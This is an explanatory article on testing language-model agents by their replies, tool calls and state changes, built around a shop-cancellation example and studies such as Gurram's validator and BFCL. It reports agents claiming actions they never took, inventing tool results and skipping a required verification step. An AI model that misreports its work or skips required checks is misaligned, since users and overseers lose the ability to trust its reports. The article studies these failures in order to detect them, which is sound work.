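# Testing language model agents by their answers or by their tool calls, state changes and messages

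## What an agent does during a run and what a test can observe

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. Companies use such agents to repair code, operate web pages and answer customers. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file, look up an order or charge a card itself. Ordinary software around the model does these things when the model's output requests them. A run therefore produces both the text that the user reads and the work that the software did, and the two may not match. A tester has to decide which of them to look at and what to compare it with.

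### One run, step by step

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of bug reports from four open-source agent projects, treats an agent as two interacting components. The model generates the next response or action, and the harness writes the prompt, parses the model's output, runs the tools and returns the results. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, makes the same division and adds that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and harness together. The same model in a new harness is therefore a different agent for testing purposes.

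In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from its instructions, the user's message and a list of tool definitions, each giving a tool's name, description and parameters. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

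In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model first calls the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness stores the call as one item, with the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. It stores the output as a second item with the same identifier. The harness therefore has a record of what the model requested and what the tool returned, independent of what the model later tells the user.

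The example for everything that follows is a small online shop. A customer called Dana writes to the shop's agent asking it to cancel order A17, and gives an email address and a postcode. The agent has three tools:

- `verify_customer` compares the email address and postcode with the customer record for the order and returns whether they match. It writes nothing to the database.
- `get_order` returns the details of an order.
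- `cancel_order` sets an order's status to "cancelled". It does so for any valid order number, whoever is asking.

The shop has one rule: the agent must verify the customer before any cancellation. The rule stands in the agent's instructions and nowhere else. No line of code enforces it, so whether the agent keeps it depends on the model. (A shop could of course build the rule into `cancel_order`, and probably should, but plenty of rules are harder to build in than this one.)

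Here is what the harness might record between Dana's request and the agent's reply:

```
call    verify_customer  {"order_id": "A17", "email": "dana@example.com", "postcode": "4107"}
return  verify_customer  {"verified": true}
call    get_order        {"order_id": "A17"}
return  get_order        {"order_id": "A17", "item": "kettle", "status": "processing"}
call    cancel_order     {"order_id": "A17"}
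return  cancel_order     {"order_id": "A17", "status": "cancelled"}
```

This, together with Dana's request and the final message, is the trace of the run, the ordered record of its messages, tool calls, arguments and results. Other writers call it a trajectory or a transcript. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents, where a system has them.

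State is the data the agent can change, as it stands at a given moment of a run. In the shop, it is the order database. Only the third tool call changes the status of order A17, from "processing" to "cancelled". *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reads, which fetch information; communications, which go to the user; and writes, which are the only actions that change the environment. It also separates lasting data, such as bookings, from session data, such as whether a customer has logged in. The shop keeps no session data.

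Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents...*, put these ideas into a compact notation. The tool-call record is a sequence of events

$$\mathcal{T} = (e_1, \ldots, e_N),$$

where each event is either a call $(\tau, \alpha)$, with tool name $\tau$ and arguments $\alpha$, or a return $(\tau, \beta)$, with result $\beta$. The environment starts in state $\sigma_0$, and $\sigma_j$ is its state after the $j$-th completed call. The run above has six events and four states, $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_3$. The first three states are identical, since verifying a customer and looking up an order change nothing.

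Few testers have a record of every event and every state in a run. Fu and colleagues point out that copying the whole environment after each step often takes too many resources, so most evaluations use the log and the final state. These evaluations can miss unauthorised actions. In Fu and colleagues' example, an agent editing a document runs a script called `audit.py`, which creates an unauthorised directory, and a later clean-up step deletes that directory before the run ends. The log shows that the script ran but not the code inside it, and the final state no longer contains the directory.

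### Four runs of the same cancellation

An agent can behave differently when it receives the same request twice, because the model's output varies between runs. The table shows four runs that start from the same database and the same message from Dana. Each tool call has the arguments and result shown in the listing above, except that the second `get_order` in run 2 returns the status "cancelled" because it comes after the cancellation.

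| Run | Tool calls, in order | Final state of A17 | Final message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `verify_customer`, `get_order`, `cancel_order` | cancelled | "All done, Dana. The kettle won't be coming." |
| 2 | `verify_customer`, `get_order`, `cancel_order`, `get_order` | cancelled | "I have cancelled order A17." |
| 3 | `verify_customer`, `get_order` | processing | "I have cancelled order A17." |
| 4 | `get_order`, `cancel_order` | cancelled | "I have cancelled order A17." |

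Run 1 is correct, although the reply contains neither the order number nor the word "cancelled", and few testers would have predicted that wording. Run 2 is also correct. The agent looked the order up once more to check that the cancellation had gone through, which took a little time and did no harm. In run 3 the agent reported a cancellation in its final message, but the order was never cancelled and the kettle will still arrive. In run 4 the agent cancelled the order without verifying the customer. The person writing may well have been Dana, but the agent had no way of knowing, and the next such request may come from somebody else.

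A run in the shop counts as correct if the agent verifies the customer before cancelling, cancels A17 without changing anything else in the database, and tells the customer only what is true. Otherwise it is faulty. The agent may choose its own wording and make extra lookups that do no harm.

Both faulty runs resemble failures that users have reported. Chen and colleagues collected 255 bug reports in which a particular model response and the harness's handling of it led to a failure. The most common symptom, with 108 reports, was a silent error, in which the agent appears to work normally but produces a wrong result without warning. Twenty of the 255 reports involved fabricated statements, and 18 of those were silent. In one of them, Codex reported that it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access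 to the tools it would have needed, and the harness had no record of any such calls. In another, an agent built with the CrewAI framework returned what looked like web search results without running its search tool. These counts don't show how often such errors occur, because people report only the errors they notice, and silent errors are easy to miss.

Cao and colleagues come closer to measuring a rate. They ran three models released in 2025 on tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, and re-examined the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. Between 27 and 78 percent of these, depending on the model and the domain, contained at least one violation. Their error types include one for each of the shop's faulty runs, "claimed not executed" for run 3 and "missing required check" for run 4. But they also include misquoted prices and misstated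 policies, so the percentages do not measure how often agents skip a step.

A language model did the first round of judging in that study. The researchers then read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent as real violations. The benchmark also caused some of the apparent failures. In one run, the customer confirmed a booking and the agent never made it. This looks just like run 3, but the simulated customer's confirmation also contained the signal that ended the conversation, so the agent never got another turn.

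A case similar to run 4 occurs in customer service. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in regulated industries, draws on an observation by tau-bench's developers that an agent can reach the correct outcome and still break policy, for instance by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

### Checks, false failures and false passes

A check is the procedure that decides whether a run passes. Software testers call it an oracle, and Anthropic's guide calls it a grader. It can be a single line of code or a person reading the trace. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a typical benchmark check, which requires the final database to match the one that a reference sequence of tool calls would have produced and the agent's messages to the user to contain certain strings.

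ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* says that a test fails if its actual result does not match its expected result. This definition is enough for a function that adds two numbers, because the tester can write down the one right answer. The expected result is harder to define for an agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can get different responses that are all acceptable. A check has to accept all of these responses and still catch real faults, and it can fail at either.

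A test produces a false failure when it fails an acceptable run, which sends an engineer looking for a bug that does not exist. It produces a false pass when it passes a faulty run, which lets a real bug reach customers. ASTQB lists nearly the same terms, "false-fail result" and "false-pass result", with "false positive" and "false negative" as their synonyms. The plainer terms are safer because the synonyms are easy to mix up, since a "positive" here is a failed test, one that reports a defect. In the shop example, a check that fails run 1 or run 2 produces a false failure, and a check that passes run 3 or run 4 produces a false pass.

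Both definitions contain the words "in fact", so applying them requires someone to know, independently of the check, whether the run was acceptable. Anthropic's guide reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking task from tau-bench's successor, found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to the customer's advantage. The benchmark marked the run as a failure, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the user than the one the test expected. By the customer's standard, this was a false failure, but the airline that wrote the policy might well say that the check was right. The shop's standard is fixed in advance to keep this kind of dispute out of the example, but real test suites cannot always avoid it.

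Cao and colleagues describe a much less debatable case, in which a simulated airline customer insisted on being a Gold member. The agent looked up the customer's profile, and the tool returned "regular". The agent still transferred the customer to a human employee with a summary that began "Gold member". The test checked only whether the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unmodified. It had done both, so the run got full marks. An employee who trusted the summary could have paid compensation to someone who wasn't entitled to it.

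### Four things to inspect

A test can inspect four things. The first is the final text, the last message the user reads. It is the easiest to collect, and for an agent that only answers questions, it may be most of what matters. For an agent that acts, the final text is a report on the work. Bolin notes that Codex's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, even though every turn ends with a message.

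The tool calls, with their arguments and results, show what the agent attempted, but an attempt can fail. For example, `cancel_order` might return an error because the parcel has already left the warehouse. A test that checks only the call, not its result, would wrongly count the order as cancelled.

State shows what the agent's actions achieved. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

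A run includes messages between agents only when several agents share the work. The shop might have one agent that talks to customers and verifies them, and a second that handles orders. The second would depend on what the first passes on, so a mistake in the handover could spoil the run even if each agent did its own part properly. Chen and colleagues describe a Codex session in which a coordinating agent started a helper and gave it a copy of the conversation so far, with a note to treat the next message as its own task. The helper ignored the note, took the copied conversation as its instructions, and started helpers of its own.

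A test can combine several of these. Anthropic's guide outlines a test for a refund request that checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. It also requires tool calls that verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 and send a confirmation. A language model then judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Each added check takes effort to write and can give a wrong verdict. The next sections cover the four in turn, starting with the final text. Rules about the order of steps, such as the shop's rule that verification comes first, are covered after tool calls and state because checking them can use both.

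## Why comparing an agent's text with an expected text misjudges it

Programmers usually test a function by comparing its output with the output they expect. For an agent, the obvious choice is to compare its reply with an expected one, such as "I have cancelled order A17" for Dana's request. This test takes a minute to write and almost no compute to run, but in the cancellation example it fails run 1, in which the agent did everything right, and passes run 3, in which the agent never cancelled the order.

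### Why the text changes from run to run

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each possible next token it computes a score $z_i$, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The number $T$ is the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a support agent with four possible next moves, treated as single tokens for simplicity. The agent can look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or refuse (−1.0). At temperature 1, these moves have probabilities 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The probability of the lookup rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2.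 Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single different draw can change the rest of the reply or the next tool call.

Sampling is the easiest cause to remove. The random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, so the same starting value gives the same draws. Developers can also set the temperature to 0, which by convention makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token. Some providers don't allow this. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 has no temperature setting for users, and *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a translation benchmark, reports the same restriction in some reasoning models.

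Temperature 0 doesn't make the output constant either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which an open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. A test that required an exact match with that text would have failed the other 922 runs. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

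This happens because computers round after each addition, which makes the result of a sum depend on its order. For example, a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server's chips add numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one scores higher.

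Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, measured the effect more widely, with five open models and batches of up to 16 requests. They repeated each request ten times at temperature 0, changing only the other requests in the batch, and compared the outputs in pairs. Only 52.59 percent of the pairs were identical. They also found that a standard routine on one type of chip gave varying results even when a request ran alone, although Thinking Machines had held that the computation gives the same result whenever the batch is the same. In one case, a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead of it.

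Tool calls seem to vary less than text under these conditions. In a separate check by Qi and colleagues, 2 of 188 requests from a tool-calling benchmark led to a different call when the batch changed. The two figures measure different things, so their ratio means little, but they suggest that much of this variation affects only the wording.

Engineers can remove the numerical variation by forcing the server to add numbers in a fixed order. This made all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' Feynman texts identical, though a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deterministic modes of two common serving programs have 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard delay per token, and reduces this to between 1.04 and 1.17 times. The statement in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) that determinism is not achievable in practice now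 looks too strong for teams that run their own servers, though teams that rent a model still depend on what the provider offers.

Providers also change the models they rent out. They can replace the weights, safety policies or serving software behind an endpoint, the address to which programs send requests, without changing the address (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by sending the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply and tested for lasting shifts in the averages. They found nine likely changes across the 14 endpoints of one provider, Fireworks (2.2 per endpoint per year), and 11 across the 71 endpoints of another, Chutes (0.8 per endpoint per year). The method can't distinguish a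 new model from new hardware, and some of these changes may not have affected users. But a change by the provider can make a previously passing test fail even when the team hasn't touched its code. Red Hat warns in its developer guide *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) that a model update can also change which tools an agent picks.

### One answer, many correct wordings

A tester could remove all this variation by using temperature 0, a deterministic server, a frozen model and a fresh copy of the same database for each run. The agent would then give the same reply to the same request every time, but that reply might still be worded differently from the expected text, for example "All done, Dana. The kettle won't be coming."

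If the agent is deterministic, the tester could run it once and record its reply as the expected text. This works until someone changes a line in the instructions, the description of a tool or the model, and teams mostly run tests because of such changes. Each change can produce a different wording, as can a customer who writes "pls cancel A17". A deterministic agent gives only one of the acceptable replies, but the others are still acceptable. Its reply can also be false, and an agent that behaved as in run 3 would give the same false report every time.

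*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same arguments. The final replies to a task matched word for word in fewer than 5 percent of comparisons, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order. The sequences of tools varied much less, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical.

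Yagubyan used temperature 1, so sampling accounts for some of the difference. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports a smaller observation at temperature 0. In each experiment, the model Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the code, all correct, with different variable names, comments and layout.

### Equality, substrings, patterns and similarity

The strictest text comparison is equality. If the expected text is "I have cancelled order A17.", run 1 fails and run 3 passes, and both verdicts are wrong. Ignoring capitals and punctuation doesn't help, because the reply in run 1 shares no sentence with the expected text.

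A substring check only requires the reply to contain a certain word or phrase. If the tester picks "cancelled" or "A17", run 1 still fails because its reply contains neither, and run 3 still passes. The looser rule also creates a new kind of false pass, such as "I have not cancelled order A17", which contains both strings.

With a pattern, usually a regular expression, the tester can list alternatives. The expression `cancell?ed|won't be coming` accepts both spellings of "cancelled" and the wording of run 1. This removes the false failure, but only because the tester has already seen run 1. Run 3 still passes. A reply such as "That's sorted, you won't be charged for the kettle" would need another alternative, and each one added is another phrase that a false report could match.

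Embedding similarity is meant to deal with paraphrase. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The check computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

and passes the reply if the result exceeds a threshold. The reply in run 3 is identical to the expected text, so its score is 1, the highest possible, and no usable threshold excludes it. Run 1 gets a lower score and passes only if the threshold is low enough. At such a threshold "I could not cancel order A17" may well pass too, because it has the same subject and most of the same words. Closeness in text is a poor guide to closeness in effect. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one selecting customers whose status is `'active'`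 and the other those whose status is `'active'` or `'pending'`. The queries look almost the same and return different customers.

Refining these methods cannot make them judge the cancellation example correctly. Runs 2, 3 and 4 have the same one-sentence final message, so any check that uses only that message, including a model judge, must give all three runs the same verdict. Run 2 is correct and the other two are faulty, so a pass verdict produces two false passes and a fail verdict produces one false failure.

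False failures are common even when the text is the only thing to check. Developers who train models on mathematics use rule-based programs to compare a model's final answer with a stored one. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that at least 99 percent of the mathematical answers these programs accept are correct, but that on average they accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of language, formatting or notation. *TinyV* (2025) gives the example of a program that rejected `f(x)=2x` because the stored answer was `f(x) = 2 x`.

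Depending on their settings, four configurations in the review accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of equivalent answers. These programs seldom pass a wrong answer, because in a mathematics exercise the answer is the whole task. False passes are a much bigger problem for agents, because an agent's reply is a report on work done elsewhere.

### Where comparing text works

Text comparison works well when the value being checked has one written form, or a few that a program can convert into one another, as with order numbers, prices, dates and email addresses. If Dana asks what the kettle cost, a test can strip currency signs and spaces from the reply and look for the price. Lists and free text are much harder to compare. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared a rule-based program with a model judge on 50,000 answers that the judge had accepted. The program accepted only 22.2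 percent of them, and lists and strings were among the worst cases. It also had trouble with multiple-choice questions when the model wrote out the option instead of giving its letter.

Red Hat's guide combines a substring check with a check on tool calls. For a question about the return policy on electronics, the reply must contain "return" and "days", and the agent must have called the tool that searches the company's knowledge base. A substring check alone would pass a reply with the wrong number of days and fail a correct one that said "within a month". The tool check at least shows that the agent looked up the policy.

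Patterns can also detect text that should never appear, such as access keys or phone numbers, because these have recognisable formats. Red Hat calls such scans a starting point and recommends a separate security review.

A fixed format makes a reply easier for a program to read, but no more truthful. The shop could require the agent to end with a line such as `A17: cancelled`, but in run 3 the agent could write that line as easily as it wrote the sentence. The comparison is much more informative when the test takes the expected value from the database or a tool's result instead of a stored sentence.

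### Scoring the same runs by text and by action

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested that idea by re-scoring 33,583 traces from 13 agents. The tasks concerned weather, calendars, medical records and a shop, with three simulated tools for each. Most of the tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so Gurram could recompute the results an agent should have seen.

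An earlier version of the study had used a loose substring rule. It passed a reply if the first 20 characters of a stored reference text appeared near its beginning, or if the reply contained one of the first few longer words of the reference. One reference was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so a reply containing the word "weather" would pass. Gurram replaced the rule with a validator, made entirely of ordinary code, that examines four things:

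- **Tools ($T$):** the agent executed every call that the task requires, in the right order where order matters.
- **Parameters ($P$):** the arguments that were actually executed agree with the request, after the validator has evened out differences in capitals, spacing, dates and times.
- **State ($S$):** the successful changes to the data are exactly the ones the task calls for.
- **Answer ($A$):** the reply contains every required value, and each price, date, temperature or identifier in it comes from the correct tool result, from the request or from a simple calculation on these. Any change that the reply reports must have happened.

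A run is correct if $T \land P \land S \land A$ holds, with $S$ left out for tasks that only read data. In the shop, run 3 would fail on tools, state and answer. Run 1 would pass unless the tester had listed the order number as a value the reply must contain. Run 4 would fail if the tester had listed `verify_customer` as a required call.

The table shows the percentage of runs marked correct for seven models under the validator, the substring rule and a panel of three model judges that compared each reply with its reference. Each row uses the same 306 traces for all three methods, except for o3-mini, which has 35.

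| Model | Validator | Substring rule | Panel of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1 | 54.3 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3 | 74.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5 | 60.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.1 | 68.3 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | 52.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6 | 63.4 | 29.4 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash is the extreme case, scoring 63.4 percent under the substring rule and 5.6 percent under the validator. It executed no tool in 94 percent of these runs, but its replies passed the substring rule because they mentioned the right city or event. The two methods also rank the models differently. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.14 between the validator and the substring rule. The seven models form 21 pairs, and the two methods put 12 of them in the same order and 9 in the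 opposite order. A team that chose a model by the substring scores would have picked GPT-4.1-mini, a reasonable choice, but would also have preferred Gemini-2.0-Flash to o3-mini.

The validator could be wrong, so Gurram compared it with human verdicts. Three people labelled 100 traces and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Against their majority verdict, the substring rule scored −0.01, no better than chance. The panel of judges scored 0.41, and 17 combinations of judge and prompt ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

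The validator's kappa against the human labels was only 0.53 on the 85 traces it could assess, but those labels may be wrong because the annotators had seen only the stored references, not the correct tool results. Gurram checked all 18 disagreements against the recomputed results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result instead. A single person made these decisions, so they deserve some caution, but the case for the validator depends more on them and on the replayed tool results than on its kappa. The simulators reproduced all 10,396 logged results that Gurram replayed.

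### A wrong argument and invented results

Gurram also tested whether each method detects a planted fault. Gurram intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London, or a date 180 days away. The tool then ran with the wrong argument and returned the result to the agent. For comparison, the same model did the same task without interference.

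Over 1,085 such pairs, the error rate measured by the validator rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent, an increase of 22.0 points (95 percent interval 18.4 to 25.5). In the 376 pairs where the agent's calls ran without any validation error after the change, it rose by 44.7 points. The panel of judges put the overall increase at 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. One reason is that the judges had already marked 67.2 percent of the undisturbed runs as wrong, which left fewer correct runs for the planted fault to spoil. Under the substring rule, the error rate fell by 3.2 points. This rule can miss the fault because a reply about the wrong city still contains words from the reference.

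An obvious objection is that the validator was bound to find an effect, because it checks executed arguments and the experiment corrupted one. The details mostly answer this. In 286 pairs the run was correct without the planted fault and wrong with it. Of these, 157 failed because the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 135 of the 157 the reply also contained values that the correct tool result didn't support. So at most 22 of the 286 depend on the argument check alone. (How to compare arguments fairly is a subject for the next section.)

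Some agents reported tool results without having run any tool. By a count that Gurram considers a lower bound, this happened in no runs of GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5 percent of Gemini-2.0-Flash runs and 42.5 percent of Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B runs. These runs resemble run 3, except that the agent in run 3 had looked up the order. To test whether the simulated tools caused this, Gurram had four OpenAI models do 80 other tasks with both simulated and real tools. The models invented results at similar rates, 13.8 percent with simulated tools and 11.6 percent with real ones.

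The choice of check also changed how well a safety measure appeared to work. Gurram built a monitor that withheld an agent's answer after repeated tool errors, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. For GPT-4o-mini, under the substring rule, the monitor cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8 to 32.8 percent. Most of that drop came from answering fewer tasks, since withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered the share to 37.1 percent. Under the validator, the monitor did worse than random withholding. It withheld answers on 186 of the tasks that the validator could score. The agent without the monitor had got 100 of these wrong, while a random selection of the same size would have included about 130 wrong answers.

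### References that contained no answers

The substring rule did badly in these results, but the references gave it little to check against. Of the 356 stored references in the test sample, 265 were task descriptions made from a template and the other 91 repeated the request. None contained a value that wasn't already in the request. If a reference had stated the actual temperature in Mumbai, a substring check could have caught many of the invented replies. The study is therefore as much evidence against poor references as against string matching, and the 63.4 percent figure is little guide to how a suite with real answers in its references would perform. Even with such a suite, an agent could still pass by guessing the right value or by reporting a cancellation that never happened.

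The harness explains many of the unexecuted calls. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. This accounts for 462 of the 469 runs by proprietary models in the planted-fault experiment that had no executed tool call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of runs in this harness, but in 93.5 percent when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The harness also gave the models no information about the tools' parameters. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy under the validator rose from 28.2 to 54.5 percent.

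The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates of error and invention are no guide to current agents. The difference between the scoring methods is more likely to carry over, because it comes from what each method checks. The validator has two further weaknesses. Gurram wrote its rules while looking at some of the same data, and 12,673 of the traces had lost their step logs, so the validator could check only the values in their replies. This partial check is more lenient. It passed 49.4 percent of the 1,040 traces scored both ways, while the full check passed 41.5 percent.

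Replacing the reference text with a reference sequence of tool calls would not have been enough. Gurram found that 360 of the benchmark's 945 checkable sequences (38 percent) contradicted the request that the agent had received. The program that generated the tasks had often drawn one product or date for the request and another for the reference. It had also ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock". Gurram therefore derived the required calls from the request. When the validator used the benchmark's sequences instead, its overall accuracy figure for the agents fell from 46.8 to 27.5 percent, although the agents had done nothing different.

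## Checking which tools were called and with what arguments

Tool calls are easier to compare than sentences. A call has a name from a short list and arguments with declared names and types, so two calls that do the same thing usually look alike. For Dana's request, a test can check for a call to `cancel_order` with the order number A17 and ignore how the agent words its reply. Run 1 passes this test, and run 3 fails because it contains no such call.

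### Matching one call

The harness sends the model a definition of each tool, with a schema that gives the parameters' types and marks the required ones. *BFCL* is one of the tests in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for language models. In a typical item, a user has a die that lands on six 60 percent of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The tool `calc_binomial_probability` requires the integers `n` (trials) and `k` (successes) and the decimal number `p` (probability of success). The expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

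A checker can compare a recorded call with this one in four steps:

1. The tool names must be equal.
2. The call must contain every required argument and none that the schema doesn't define. A call without `p` fails here.
3. Each argument must have the declared type. The text `"twenty"` fails as a value for `n`.
4. Each value must equal the expected one. A call with `n=5` and `k=20` gets through the first three steps and fails here.

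A failure in the first three steps usually means the agent picked the wrong tool or wrote a malformed call. A failure in the fourth means the agent made a valid call but asked for the wrong thing, as in the faults that Gurram planted.

The fourth step needs normalisation, because the same value can be written in several ways. *DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse data, compares an agent's results with stored ones using rules that also suit arguments. Its evaluator strips surrounding spaces, accepts commas in large numbers, rounds to a set precision, converts times with a time zone to UTC, and treats "true", "yes" and "1" as the same value. It does not change capitalisation in ordinary text.

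Each such rule assumes that the difference it ignores doesn't affect what the tool does, which is sometimes false. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, a benchmark for voice agents, gives the example of a user who asks for `final_report.pdf` to be moved. The speech recogniser writes "final report.pdf", the agent passes that name on, and the tool finds no such file. A checker that ignored spaces and underscores would have marked the call as correct. Similarly, a checker should sort the expected and actual lists before comparing them if the tool takes a list of orders to cancel, but not if it takes the stops on a delivery route, where the sequence matters.

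### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The die example comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the best-known benchmark for tool calls. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's method as evaluation by abstract syntax tree, the structure that a parser builds from source code. The tree for `cancel_order( order_id = 'A17' )` contains the function name and one named argument with its value, but not the spacing or the style of the quotation marks. The checker compares the function name and arguments instead of the characters.

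*APIGen* (2024) explains that BFCL's tree check covers function names, required parameters and data types. For the values, the benchmark stores lists of accepted answers, so an item can allow more than one spelling of a city's name. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) adds that BFCL compares lists in order, and that an item with several expected calls passes only if all of them match. Because the method needs no model judge, *Notation Matters* (2026) calls BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it used.

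The current version of BFCL is V4, according to PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, which lists the scoring package as release 2026.3.23. V1 introduced the syntax-tree check, V2 added functions contributed by users and companies, V3 added multi-turn tasks, and V4 added web search, memory and sensitivity to formats. BFCL scores the multi-turn tasks by the state the agent leaves and the responses it got, rather than by the tree check, probably because a longer task has too many valid sequences of calls to list. Experts still disagreed with BFCL V4's verdict on 40 of 200 tasks in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, an audit by Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026).

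### Matching a whole run

Most runs contain several calls, so the tester also has to decide which differences between the recorded and expected sequences to allow. The table applies five common rules to the four cancellation runs. The reference trace is the sequence from run 1: `verify_customer`, `get_order`, `cancel_order`. Two calls match if they have the same name and arguments, and repeated calls count separately.

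| Rule | The run passes if | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | it has the same calls in the same order | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Same order, extras allowed | the expected calls appear in order, possibly with others around them | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Any order | it has the same calls, in whatever order | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Superset | it has at least the expected calls | pass | pass | fail | fail |
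| Subset | it has no calls beyond the expected ones | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Only runs 1 and 2 are correct, so the "same order, extras allowed" and "superset" rules get all four right. The exact and any-order rules wrongly fail run 2 because of its harmless second lookup. The subset rule is wrong about three of the four. It detects unnecessary calls, but an agent that does nothing satisfies it.

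The two rules that do well here also miss some errors. A superset check would pass an agent that cancelled the order before verifying Dana. Both rules would pass an agent that cancelled A17 correctly and then cancelled A18 too, because they allow extra calls.

A flat list of calls can also hide a fault, because many models can request several tools in one response. If the agent requests `verify_customer` and `cancel_order` together, the list shows them in the right order, even though the agent requested the cancellation before receiving the verification result. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditKIT, a library that keeps calls grouped by response to catch this fault. A tester writes `[[a, b], [c]]` to specify that `a` and `b` are independent and that `c` depends on them, and a separate score falls when the agent requests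 dependent calls together.

### Precision and recall over calls

Instead of a pass or a fail, a check can report how closely a run matches. Let $P$ be the calls in the run, $R$ the expected calls, and $M$ the pairs that match, with each call in at most one pair. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M|}{|R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

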